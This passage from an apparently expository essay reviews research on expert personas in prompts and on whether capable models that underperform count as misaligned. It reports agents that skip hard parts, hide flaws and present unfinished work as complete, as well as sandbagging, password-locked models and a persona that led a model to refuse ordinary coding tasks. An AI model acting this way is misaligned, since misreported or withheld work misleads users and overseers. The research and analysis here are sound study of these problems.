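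Khan and colleagues also replaced "expert" with "amateur" or removed the word. Both changes usually lowered accuracy compared with the best prompt, but nearly any change to a prompt chosen for its high score will do that. Comparing the two altered prompts with each other avoids this problem. The "amateur" prompt scored lower than the one with no adjective in 17 of 18 cases, typically by one or two points, so the level of skill in a persona has a real but small effect.

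### When personas lower accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU. The model scored 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so chance can't explain drops this large.

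Their larger comparison covers five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last two in the table are reasoning-distilled, meaning their developers trained them on reasoning written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. "Any" is the average over all 12 personas, and "matched" is the persona chosen for the subject. The quality scores come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers from 1 to 10.

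| Model | MMLU, none | MMLU, any | MMLU, matched | Quality, none | Quality, any | Quality, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 |

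Every model lost accuracy on MMLU, by 1 to 22 points. The matched expert did not consistently outperform the average persona on either measure. In the reasoning-distilled models, every persona raised the quality scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever expertise it named. Hu and colleagues conclude that these gains come from the added text, which strengthens the model's chain of reasoning, and not from the expertise.

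Some scores for individual skills did rise with a matched expert. Llama's score for extracting information from a text rose from 5.55 to 7.20, and Qwen's writing score rose from 7.20 to 7.30. Each skill has only ten tasks, so a change as small as Qwen's could easily be chance.

To explain the pattern, the researchers propose that personas help with what models learn in post-training, such as tone and format, and interfere with the recall of facts from pretraining. Several of their own results don't fit:

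- Mistral's scores fell for all eight skills, including writing and roleplay. Extraction, which should have improved, fell from 8.98 to 6.25.
- The researchers list reasoning without examples among the abilities that come from pretraining, but count the reasoning tasks, where scores rose, as a matter of format. Sorting skills by their results makes the theory hard to refute.
- Llama scored 21.8% on social science questions with its matched persona. There are four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still score about 25%.

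The last result suggests a problem with how the model expresses its answers. For each MMLU question, the researchers showed the model five solved examples and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, rather than letting it write an answer. A persona could disturb those probabilities without affecting the model's stored knowledge, for instance by making the model more likely to begin its response with a sentence.

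For social science and the group of miscellaneous subjects, the study's matched persona was a description of a helpful assistant, not an expert. In the five-model comparison, Qwen's entire loss came from these two groups, while its scores in science and the humanities stayed the same with the matching expert personas. A separate chart in the paper shows losses in all four groups, so the evidence on actual expert personas is mixed even for Qwen.

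The paper also describes a remedy called PRISM. A model answers each practice question with and without a persona and compares the two answers. The researchers train a small set of extra weights to imitate the persona answers the model judged better, along with a switch that turns those weights on or off. With PRISM, Qwen's MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7% and its quality score rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The switch turned on the new weights for only about 6% of MMLU questions, so Qwen kept its accuracy there mainly by leaving the persona out.

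### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Salewski and colleagues compared experts with other personas and found a benefit, while Zheng and colleagues compared them with no persona and found none. Both results can be right if a poor persona lowers accuracy more than a good one raises it. The author mixture predicts this for post-trained models, because they already write like a careful author and so a persona can make them much worse but only slightly better. The results for amateurs, careless students and irrelevant names all fit that prediction.

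How much an expert persona can improve accuracy depends on the task, the model and the subject. The large gains on the letter puzzle came from a 2023 model that answered too quickly unless prompted to reason. Models that reason by default don't need a persona for that. In the nine models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, expert personas raised accuracy or left it unchanged in history, but lowered it or left it unchanged in physics and engineering.

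Longer personas can help or hurt, depending on what they contain and what kind of answer the model must give. A description that restates the task or outlines the answer can help when the model writes its answer out, but it mostly distracts the model when the answer is a single letter. Hu and colleagues wrote their personas using the method from *ExpertPrompting*, so the two studies reached opposite conclusions about very similar prompts.

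The remaining difference between those two studies is how they scored answers. Model judges give higher scores to longer, more polished answers, which Hu and colleagues found when they had Mistral grade its own. It chose the math persona's version in 68% of comparisons, even though that persona lowered its math score from the separate judge by almost three points. In one case, the answer without the persona gave the correct probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, 35/36, while the persona's answer wrongly counted nine ways to roll less than 3. Answer keys catch such errors, but they can't measure any effect a persona has on open-ended answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested that effect with 38 expert roles.

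Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or several years old. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) tested a much newer one, Claude Sonnet 5, with one-line personas of four named experts. On engineering tasks with planted problems, the model found 94% to 97% of the problems with or without a persona, which left almost no room for a gain. But on 20 questions about positions the experts had taken in little-known sources, the model with a persona attributed a wrong position to the expert in one to three answers, depending on the grader, compared with none without a persona. These numbers are too small to be significant on their own, but all four graders found that the model in character sometimes named a position where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

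## What personas change in code, style and willingness

Even when an expert persona barely changes accuracy, it can make an answer longer, more cautious or more technical. An unsuitable persona can also lead a model to refuse a task.

### More depth, less clarity

For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question under four conditions:

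- with no role;
- with a generic line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist";
- with one of 38 longer role prompts, which a program selected by comparing its text with the question;
- with one of the same 38 prompts, which another model selected from the closest matches.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which condition had produced it. The table shows the scores for four of these qualities and the overall average.

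| Condition | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert line | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Role selected by text similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 3.99 | 4.35 |
| Role selected by a model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

Every kind of role made answers deeper and less clear, and none made them more accurate. Safety rose with the longer role prompts but fell slightly with the generic line. The longer prompts were written to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so part of the trade-off between depth and clarity comes from the model following its prompt. The generic line didn't encourage either, yet it also made answers deeper and less clear, to a smaller degree.

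The effect also depended on the type of question. On questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, the best role condition scored 4.40, compared with 4.38 for no role. On questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, no role scored highest, at 4.44, and the same role condition scored 4.32.

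The paper's explanation is plausible. With a longer role prompt, answers contained more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. The caveats and recommendations can help someone deciding whether to see a doctor, but such additions mostly make an explanation of inflation longer. Still, the gain on advice was only about a quarter of the loss on explanations, and both were measured by a single model judge. If that judge scored long, technical answers too highly, it overstated the gain in depth.

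### Two engineers and a librarian

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested how personas affect programming. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve tasks in Python and TypeScript, with five attempts at each. The system prompt contained either no persona or a biography several paragraphs long. The biographies describe Maya, a senior engineer who likes structure; Ron, a minimalist engineer at a start-up; and Linnea, a research librarian. None of them gives instructions for writing code.

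| Persona | Opus 4.8: length | Opus 4.8: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length | GPT-5.5: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% | – | 97% |
| Maya | +16% | 87% | −3% | 96% |
| Ron | −30% | 90% | −25% | 96% |
| Linnea | −20% | 67% | −9% | 95% |

Neither engineer persona raised the share of tests passed, but both models already passed nearly all of them, so the experiment can't show whether such a persona would help with harder work. Style did change. Ron's answers were much shorter in both models, and Opus's five solutions to the same task became more alike. However, Ron's biography describes his code as usually shorter than his teammates', and the models may have treated that as an instruction.

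Linnea's biography contains nothing about code, but in 55 of 60 responses Opus included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve responses contained no code, even though every prompt asked for a complete code block. GPT-5.5 added no disclaimers and wrote code in every response except one that hit the length limit, which the researchers excluded.

Refusals can't fully explain the fall in Opus's score, which Salomon and colleagues attribute to hedging and refusing rather than to worse code. The average fell by 25 percentage points, and 12 refusals in 60 responses can account for at most 20 of those. The rest of the loss came from responses that contained code. On one debugging task, Opus wrote code in all five attempts as Linnea and passed only 38% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 passed 88% with the same persona.

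The refusals came from just three of the twelve tasks. After accounting for differences between tasks, the researchers no longer found a clear difference between the two models in how personas affected correctness (p = 0.12). The evidence for a difference in disclaimers is much stronger, because on every task most of Opus's responses contained one. However, the researchers decided to count disclaimers only after seeing the responses, so this result needs to be replicated with other personas and models.

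### Personas that describe the user

A prompt can also describe the person asking. There is less reason to expect the model to match the quality of its answer to this description than to an identity it is given. Beginners often ask people who know more than they do, so a beginner's question is weak evidence that a poor answer will follow.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B on 1,055 programming problems. Each model attempted the problems with each of 18 descriptions of the developer it was assisting, and with no description. The descriptions combined three nationalities, three genders, and either one or seven years of experience.

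| Description of the user | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Senior developer (average of nine) | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Junior developer (average of nine) | 65.4% | 40.9% |

Both models wrote correct programs slightly more often for users described as senior developers than for those described as junior, by about one point for Gemini and half a point for GPT-OSS. But neither model's results followed the order expected if it were matching the user's apparent skill, which would put senior developers first, users with no description second and junior developers last.

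Gemini scored lower with each of the 18 descriptions, but only one drop, of 3.6 points, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. All 18 were compared with the same single run without a description, so if that run scored slightly high by chance, every description would look harmful.

GPT-OSS scored higher with every description, probably because it finished more answers rather than because it wrote better code. It ran out of tokens on 275 of the 1,055 problems without a description and on an average of 203 with one, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. A description led to an average of 48 more correct answers, so the 72 fewer unfinished ones could account for the whole gain.

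The descriptions had a clearer effect on Gemini's style. About 65% of its responses contained a greeting tied to the user's culture, such as "Olá", and many included whole phrases in the user's language. Its code's score on a maintainability index, which combines code length and complexity, fell by an average of 7.4 points for junior developers and 3.1 for senior ones. Gupta and colleagues note that the foreign-language text could have lowered the index by adding lines. GPT-OSS showed no significant change in maintainability. The researchers chose the wording that drew the most references to the user's background, so the effects may be weaker in ordinary use.

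Users who claim expertise can even get less complete answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) audited six models on advice about quitting smoking. Most of them gave self-described experts fewer basic facts, such as those about prescription medicines and quit lines, than they gave novices who asked the same question. The expert personas also differed from the others in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the only cause. But leaving out what an expert presumably knows is a natural way to adapt to a reader, and it doesn't involve imitating the reader's skill.

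### Novice and expert requests

A much larger gap appears when the wording of the request changes. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya et al., 2026) tested six model configurations on 304 questions about databases. The models answered in either SQL or Python with the pandas data library. Each question came in its original wording and in "novice" and "expert" versions. The table shows the average accuracy when the models wrote code without visible reasoning.

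| Wording of the request | SQL | pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 27.5% | 18.9% |
| Original | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Expert | 91.7% | 64.1% |

The two versions don't contain the same information, so this result may not show that competent questions produce competent answers. Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), who created the requests, describe the differences in *BIRD-Persona*. Novice requests use business terms and leave details implicit. Expert requests name the tables and columns, give the exact values, state how to handle ties and missing data, and specify the order of the output columns.

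Suppose a bank stores the status of each loan as a letter, with D meaning that the customer is behind on payments. A novice might ask, "How many customers are behind on their loans?" An expert might ask for "the number of distinct `client_id` values in `loan` where `status = 'D'`", which is almost the query itself in English. A model that gets only the expert's version right may have failed the novice's just because it didn't know what D meant.

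Hill and colleagues measured this difference by calculating how closely each request's wording matched each table name, column name and value in the correct SQL query, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average match was 0.57 for novice requests, 0.64 for the originals and 0.96 for expert requests. They state that "novice" and "expert" describe the wording, not the skill of the person asking.

The scoring method probably widened the gap further. Leelar and colleagues required the output to match the reference result after some automatic normalisation, so an answer with a reasonable but different choice of columns could fail. Hill and colleagues required only that the output be equivalent in meaning. In their larger study of nine models, SQL accuracy was 56.1% for novice requests and 88.9% for expert ones, a gap half as wide. The two studies used different models and samples, so scoring may not explain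 all of the difference.

The accuracy gap is therefore mostly, and perhaps entirely, a gap in information. In a statistical model that adjusted for ambiguity, difficulty and several other factors, both specificity and the novice or expert label remained associated with correct answers. The label's association may reflect a separate effect of tone. But the specificity measure covers only names and values, so the association could also reflect other details that expert requests add, such as column order. Isolating tone would require giving the same details in casual and in technical language, which neither study did.

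One result from Leelar and colleagues counts against a broad version of quality matching, in which a model lowers its standards after any sloppy text. They shuffled the words of a step-by-step outline for a task and placed the result before some requests for that task. Averaged over the six configurations, this scrambled plan raised SQL accuracy on novice requests from 27.5% to 32.6%. Coherent reasoning steps brought no reliable improvement in any of the main comparisons. The researchers don't know why the scrambled text helped, but it contained words relevant to the task.

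A real user's wording is also a poor guide to their skill. In a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found that novices wrote longer queries with more jargon than experts did. The novices had copied much of their wording from the exam questions.

### What an expert's own material adds

If detail in the request matters more than its tone, giving a model an expert's work should help more than naming the expert. Kassis tested this with MIMEO, a tool that searches the web for a named person's essays, talks and interviews and compiles their ideas and quotations into a file for an agent. The table gives fuller results for the 20 questions about little-known positions. Most of these questions asked for a particular phrase or quotation. The middle column shows the main grader's results, and the last column shows the range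 across all four graders.

| What the agent received | Correct answers | Answers naming the wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 20 | 0 |
| One-line persona | 5 of 20 | 1–3 |
| Profile written from a model's memory | 9 of 20 | 3–4 |
| Passages found by keyword search | 17 of 20 | 0–1 |
| MIMEO file | 20 of 20 | 0 |

The perfect score means little, because Kassis wrote the questions from material that the file was built to contain. Comparing the title with no title is more useful, and it showed that naming the expert didn't help the agent recall what the expert had said. A long profile without sources didn't help either. Passages from the expert's work helped a great deal, even when a simple keyword search supplied them. The study was too small to show whether the compiled file is better than the search.

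The expert's manner was recognizable without such material. On short, open requests for advice, judges picked which of four experts the agent had been given. They were right 67% to 83% of the time with the one-line persona and 63% to 92% with the MIMEO file, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding about 7,000 characters of task material to the request lowered these rates by around 20 percentage points.

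We still don't know whether the expert's judgement transferred. Kassis wrote 16 new scenarios that required a decision based on one of the expert's principles, without naming the expert. The agent made the expected choice for the expected reason in 94% to 100% of them, whether it had the file, a title or nothing. A better test would use cases where the expert disagrees with the model's usual advice. A file also helps only if the agent reads it. When Kassis let the agent decide whether to open the file, it did so in 5 of 16 runs.

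### Why a title does less than shown work

At least three things could explain why an expert title raises quality less than a sample of good work does, and they can all be true at once.

The best-supported explanation is that a title can't supply missing knowledge. In the MIMEO test, the source material helped but the name did not. The gap between novice and expert requests also shows how much a model gains from details it could not have guessed. But missing knowledge can't fully explain the effects of including examples of work in a prompt, since buggy examples lowered Codex's scores on unrelated problems without removing any of its knowledge.

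Another possible reason is that post-training already steers models toward competent answers, so an expert title adds little. This fits the programming results, where two engineer personas brought no gain and a librarian persona made one model much worse. The evidence is only indirect, because the same pattern would appear on tasks the model nearly always solves, whatever its default. A competent default also doesn't explain why good work in the context still helps post-trained models. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, secure neighbouring applications improved what agents wrote, perhaps by supplying knowledge, such as which check a piece of code needs.

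The remaining explanation is that a claimed title is weak evidence of quality. Anyone can write "I am an expert", but correct code is hard to write without skill. In the earlier example with careful and careless programmers, suppose such a claim is 1.2 times as likely to come before careful code as before careless code. The claim would then lower a base model's forecast bug rate from 30% to 28%, while three clean functions would lower it to 16%.

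This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. The Copilot experiment by Pearce and colleagues comes closest, but the database function that had more effect than an author's name supplied both useful information and evidence of skill.

A proper test would start the same set of tasks with either an expert title or three correct solutions to unrelated problems, and run each version on a base model and its post-trained descendant. If titles fail only because post-trained models already produce their best work without them, a title should clearly help the base model. If titles fail because they are weak evidence that good work will follow, the base model should improve after the solutions but hardly at all after the title. The tasks would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. The test would also need a set of examples in the same format but with buggy code,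 to separate the effect of correct solutions from the effect of seeing any examples.

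## Whether underperforming while capable is misalignment

On the same problems, Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Chen and colleagues classify this as misalignment, a mismatch between what a system does and what its user wants, rather than a lack of skill. The distinction matters because a larger model with more training will often gain a skill it lacked, but making a model larger may not help if it already has the skill and doesn't use it.

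### The definition

Chen and colleagues informally call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of doing something people want but "chooses" not to. If it lacks the ability, it is just incompetent. The quotation marks are theirs, and they say it is unclear to what extent a model like Codex has intentions. An appendix to their paper therefore replaces the informal definition with conditions that experiments can test.

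The appendix starts with capability. A model is capable of a task X if it has the capacity for X, even if that capacity is latent and doesn't show in normal use. Either of these findings is enough to establish it:

- Someone can get the model to do X by prompting it, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its pre-training used, by altering the network directly, or by some other technique that draws on existing abilities and doesn't add new ones.
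- The model is capable of some other task Y, and it would have to do X in order to do Y.

For example, a model that reliably repairs off-by-one errors must be able to find them, even if it overlooks them when reviewing code.

A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and if it is both:

- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

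The last condition rules out counting misunderstandings as misalignment. Suppose a teacher wants a program with a deliberate bug for a class exercise, another user wants a working one, and both send the same request. A model that gives one of them the wrong version isn't misaligned, because it couldn't tell which version each user wanted.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them could still be misaligned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

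### Applying it to the buggy prompts

The Codex experiment supports some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Basis in the experiment |
|---|---|
| The user prefers code without bugs | Assumed, though some prompts asked for correct code |
| Codex writes code with more bugs than it needs to | Measured, by the lower pass rate after buggy examples |
| Codex is capable of better code | Inferred from the higher pass rate after correct examples |
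| Codex can tell which kind of code the user wants | Assumed |

The inference about capability is sound. The correct examples solved unrelated problems, so they improved Codex's output without revealing the answers, as the definition requires of a prompt. But because the evidence is a difference between two rates, it shows only that Codex could write correct code more often, not that it could have solved any particular problem it got wrong.

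Chen and colleagues' claim that Codex could tell what the user wanted assumes that fine-tuning could easily teach it to detect the comment asking for correct code. This assumption is almost certainly true, because the comment was a fixed line of text that a simple search could find. However, detecting a fixed line is much easier than working out what a user wants. A better test would be to collect many differently worded requests, some for working code and some for deliberately faulty code, fine-tune Codex on a few of them, and check whether it could classify the rest. The claim has even less support for the prompts without the comment, where Codex had nothing to go on except that programmers generally want their code to work.

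Chen and colleagues also conclude that Codex wrote significantly worse code than it could when the prompt contained no examples. By their definition, Codex was misaligned in ordinary use, and so is any model whose answers improve with a better prompt that adds no information. The definition is so broad that it covers small, harmless shortfalls as well as serious ones.

### Counting cases in ordinary use

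In 2021, Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper and later founded the evaluation organisation METR, proposed measuring this by how often a model does obviously worse than it could. Researchers would first list what they were confident that models could and couldn't do. Barnes credited the largest models of the time with near-perfect English grammar and the ability to write a requested number of sentences, but she didn't credit them with long mental arithmetic or knowledge of obscure facts. Human labellers would then compare a model's answers with a description of good performance. An answer of the wrong length would count against the model's alignment, but a mistake about an obscure fact would not.

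Many answers would be hard to classify, so the result would be a range. Suppose labellers read 1,000 answers and judge 120 to be clearly worse than the model could do, 700 to be clearly as good as it could do, and 180 to be unclear. The rate of obvious misalignment is then between 12% and 30%. Better instructions for the labellers would narrow the range.

Barnes also counted a prompt that improves an answer as evidence of underperformance only if it adds no information about the task, so that it wouldn't help a human either. This rule excludes several of the gains in earlier sections, because the prompts contained information that would help a human programmer. The "expert" database requests named the right columns, and some of the generated code comments came from a model that had read the corrected line.

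Another part of the proposal would test whether a model can tell what the user wants. Researchers would fine-tune the model on a small set of human judgments of whether answers met the user's intent. They would then count how often it gave answers that it would classify as failures. A high count would be informative but not conclusive, since people and models can often recognise a mistake they couldn't have avoided.

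Barnes thought the metric would mainly show whether companies were applying the alignment methods they already had, and she didn't present it as a test for dangerous AI. She expected it to be harder to use on models trained with an automatic score, because a model that still fails after direct training on a task probably can't do it. In such models, it is easier to find cases where the score differs from what the user wants. The difficulty of using the metric on these models matters more now that developers use so much reinforcement learning.

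### Confusion and trade-offs

One objection is that buggy prompts may confuse a model. This would be a robustness failure, in which a model does well on familiar input but badly on input unlike its training data. Codex would then be incapable of writing good code after a buggy prompt, and the definition of misalignment wouldn't apply. Chen and colleagues think this played little part, because bad code is common on GitHub and they chose common types of bug.

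That reply is reasonable but incomplete. HumanEval's descriptions often include examples of expected outputs, so a buggy solution can contradict the text directly above it. Such contradictions are probably rarer on GitHub than bugs are. Later work provides a stronger reply. When Nam and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with wrong suggestions in its context, its score on school science questions rose to the level it reached without any wrong suggestion. The model evidently already had the knowledge, and a modest amount of training was enough to make it use that knowledge in a bad context. Nobody has reported the same test on Codex.

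Another objection is that users want several things from an answer. They may want code to be short, readable and fast as well as correct, so failing at one of these doesn't show that the answer is worse overall. Defining A as the best answer by the user's standards, and B as any worse one, would address this but make capability harder to demonstrate. A model that writes correct code under one prompt and readable code under another may not be able to write code that is both.

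This objection is weak against the Codex result, because an off-by-one error doesn't make a function shorter or clearer in any way a user would value. It is stronger for coding agents that follow a repository's insecure conventions, although those agents often continued after a warning.

Individual cases can mislead too. A model that guessed at random whether the user wanted A or B would be right half the time, so half of its failures would look as though it had known what the user wanted. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model can distinguish A from B over many cases.

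### How much fine-tuning counts

Whether a model is capable of something depends on how much help it may receive. Chen and colleagues allow fine-tuning on "a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training", but that limit is very loose. Codex was trained on 100 billion tokens of code, and one thousandth of that is still about the length of several hundred long books, which is enough to teach a model new things. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions, scored 37.7% on pass@1, up from 28.8%. Under the definition, it is unclear whether the original model was already capable of the higher score.

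*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across typical examples of a task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. If the task is to translate French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out don't count, so a model can be capable in the Codex sense without possessing the capability in this one.

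Their experiments suggest that measuring how little training a model needs to show a hidden skill is better than choosing a cut-off. The researchers hid skills in models by training them to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one when it didn't. For example, one model based on DeepSeek-7B wrote programs about as badly as the far smaller Pythia-1B unless the prompt included the password. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

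Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so recovery from so little data is strong evidence that the model already had the skill. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

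Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers, often worked too, but it failed when the locked model's attempts were almost never good enough to reward, as happened in mathematics with a model locked to imitate Pythia-1B.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that hidden skills may be harder to recover in natural cases. They had specifically trained their models to do the tasks well whenever the password was present, which may have made the skills unusually easy to bring out. In a test with very small networks, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Failing to recover a skill with a few demonstrations is therefore weaker evidence about whether the model has it than succeeding is.

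### Whether a predictor can be misaligned

There was also a dispute over the word "intent". In the Alignment Newsletter, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah welcomed the Codex experiment because it showed what he expected from dangerously misaligned systems. They would "know" how to do what people want but wouldn't be "motivated" to do it.

A reader replied that this language credited the model with more agency than the evidence supported. In the reader's view, a model like GPT-3 simulates the processes that produce text. Its training taught it to find the most probable continuation, not to work out what the user meant. The reader therefore considered continuing buggy code with buggy code the intended behaviour, which anyone who understood how Codex worked would have expected.

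Shah answered that he had said the model lacked a motive to help, without attributing any other motive to it. Words like "know" and "capable" don't imply goals either, since one can say that Google Maps knows about traffic and is capable of predicting journey times. More importantly, he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what its developers had trained it to do. Researchers already call a system misaligned when it earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want, even though it does what its training rewarded. The reader eventually agreed that "misalignment" was the right word.

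Shah has the better argument about the word "misalignment", because knowing that the model predicted faithfully doesn't help a user whose code is broken. The conditions in the Codex paper also refer only to outputs and abilities, so they can apply to a system with no intentions, which makes "intent misaligned" a misleading name. But the reader's point matters for predicting behaviour. Unlike a system that pursued its own goal, a model without motives has no reason to do harm and can be redirected with a different prompt.

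Chen and colleagues explain this behavior without assuming a hidden goal. They say Codex is better understood as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful. Its training objective explains why, since a predictor has a lower loss if it expects more bugs after buggy code, as the example with careful and careless programmers showed. Chen and colleagues even expected Codex to introduce some flaws after fairly good prompts, because fairly good code on GitHub also contains flaws.

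On this account, the developers specified the wrong objective. They trained Codex to predict GitHub code, but users wanted working programs. The results fit this account, since Codex did better when the context made correct code more likely. A model with a hidden preference for bad code should have kept adding bugs after correct examples, more often than the training data would predict.

### A rejected draft and a persona without effect

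The definition is harder to apply to reasoning models that correctly reject a wrong draft and then answer poorly themselves. After GPT-OSS-20B had declared a draft incorrect, it answered 25.0% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 44.8% on the same questions without a draft. Taken literally, the definition counts this as misalignment, because the user wanted correct answers, the model could produce more of them without the draft, and it had no reason to think that anyone wanted a wrong answer.

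The definition covers only some of the errors, however. Out of every 100 answers after a rejected draft, 75 were wrong, but about 55 would have been wrong anyway. The definition clearly applies to about 20 of the 75, or more if the draft also helped on some questions. Rejecting the draft also doesn't show that the model knew its own new answer was wrong, because the model had judged only the draft and then made a new mistake under its influence.

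This looks more like a robustness failure than the Codex result does. GPT-OSS-20B seems to have been able to recover after rejecting a draft, but not reliably. The Nemotron models, which have the same general kind of architecture, partly or fully recovered. That counts against Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that current architectures may have no way to truly reset their reasoning after reading a draft, which would mean GPT-OSS-20B could not have done better with the draft in its context. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on examples that start again from scratch also raised its accuracy after a correct rejection on three of four competition sets, in one case from 28.5% to 52.9%, though accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.7% on the other. Cheng and colleagues caution that the runs with a correct rejection differ between models, so these figures are only a rough guide.

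When an expert persona such as "You are an experienced physicist" leaves a model's score unchanged, the model may still be able to do better. A model is capable if *some* suitable technique gets the better answer from it, and a persona is only one technique. Greenblatt and colleagues argue more generally that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found might reveal it.

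When Codex's prompt contained buggy examples, asking it to write correct code barely helped, but replacing the examples with correct ones did. Researchers who had tried only the instruction might have concluded that Codex couldn't do any better. Similarly, when a persona has no effect, the model may be at its limit, or it may have an unused ability that the persona doesn't bring out. Combining prompts, examples and light fine-tuning gives better evidence. If none of them improves the score, a hidden ability is less likely, though still possible.

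A persona that lowers the score is more informative, because the model's score without a persona shows that it can do better. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, passed far fewer tests as a librarian than without a persona. Whether that is misalignment depends on what people wanted. The user asked for code, but whoever wrote the system prompt asked for a librarian, and a librarian might well decline to program.

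### Deliberate underperformance

The definition doesn't depend on why a model underperforms, so it would put Codex in the same category as a model that hid its abilities on purpose. Researchers usually call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model might sandbag on a safety test, for example, so that its developers would release it.

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an interview by Filan, Barnes said some underperformance is almost the default. In the clearest cases, a pre-trained model imitates someone who gets things wrong. Assistants also gave up on tasks they could do, or asked a question when there was no user to answer it. She didn't think the models of the time were underperforming strategically, because scheming without leaving a trace would have required far more advanced reasoning than they could manage even when writing their thoughts out. She expected deliberate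 underperformance to become more plausible in later models, and her argument for dismissing it applies only to models as limited as those of 2024.

Deliberate underperformance differs in practice because the model controls how well it performs. Barnes argued that a hidden capability is most worrying if the model can reliably use it when it needs to. Codex couldn't do that, because its performance rose and fell with the quality of the examples. Deliberate underperformance should instead depend on signs that the model is being tested, for example, or that a high score would have consequences. An experiment can vary those signs while keeping the quality of the context fixed.

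Fine-tuning can't make this distinction, because recovering a skill shows that the model had it but not why the model wasn't using it. The password-locked models had no motive for hiding their skills, and fine-tuning on a few demonstrations still recovered them.

### How the question looks in current agents

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the most detailed case that recent models perform worse than they are able to. The essay draws mainly on its author's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, these agents often stopped early, skipped the difficult parts and presented the result as finished.

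In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach". When the author asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

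Such admissions were typical. In another project, an agent built a set of questions that accidentally contained part of their own answers. It showed a sample without comment, but identified the problem at once when asked if there were any issues. This comes close to meeting the definition, since the agent could recognise the flaw and any user would want to know about it. Sun and colleagues tested agents more systematically and found the same gap between what the agents could identify when asked and what they reported unprompted.

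The essay attributes the behaviour mainly to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where an answer that looks complete can earn as much reward as one that is complete. The author calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and doubts that it involves coherent hidden goals or intentional sabotage. As with Codex, the problem lies in the specified objective, but the consequences are worse for the user because these agents produced reports that made the faults harder to notice, whereas Codex left its bugs in plain view. The essay also suggests that agents pick up on problems in earlier outputs and then behave worse themselves, which would extend quality matching from code to conduct.

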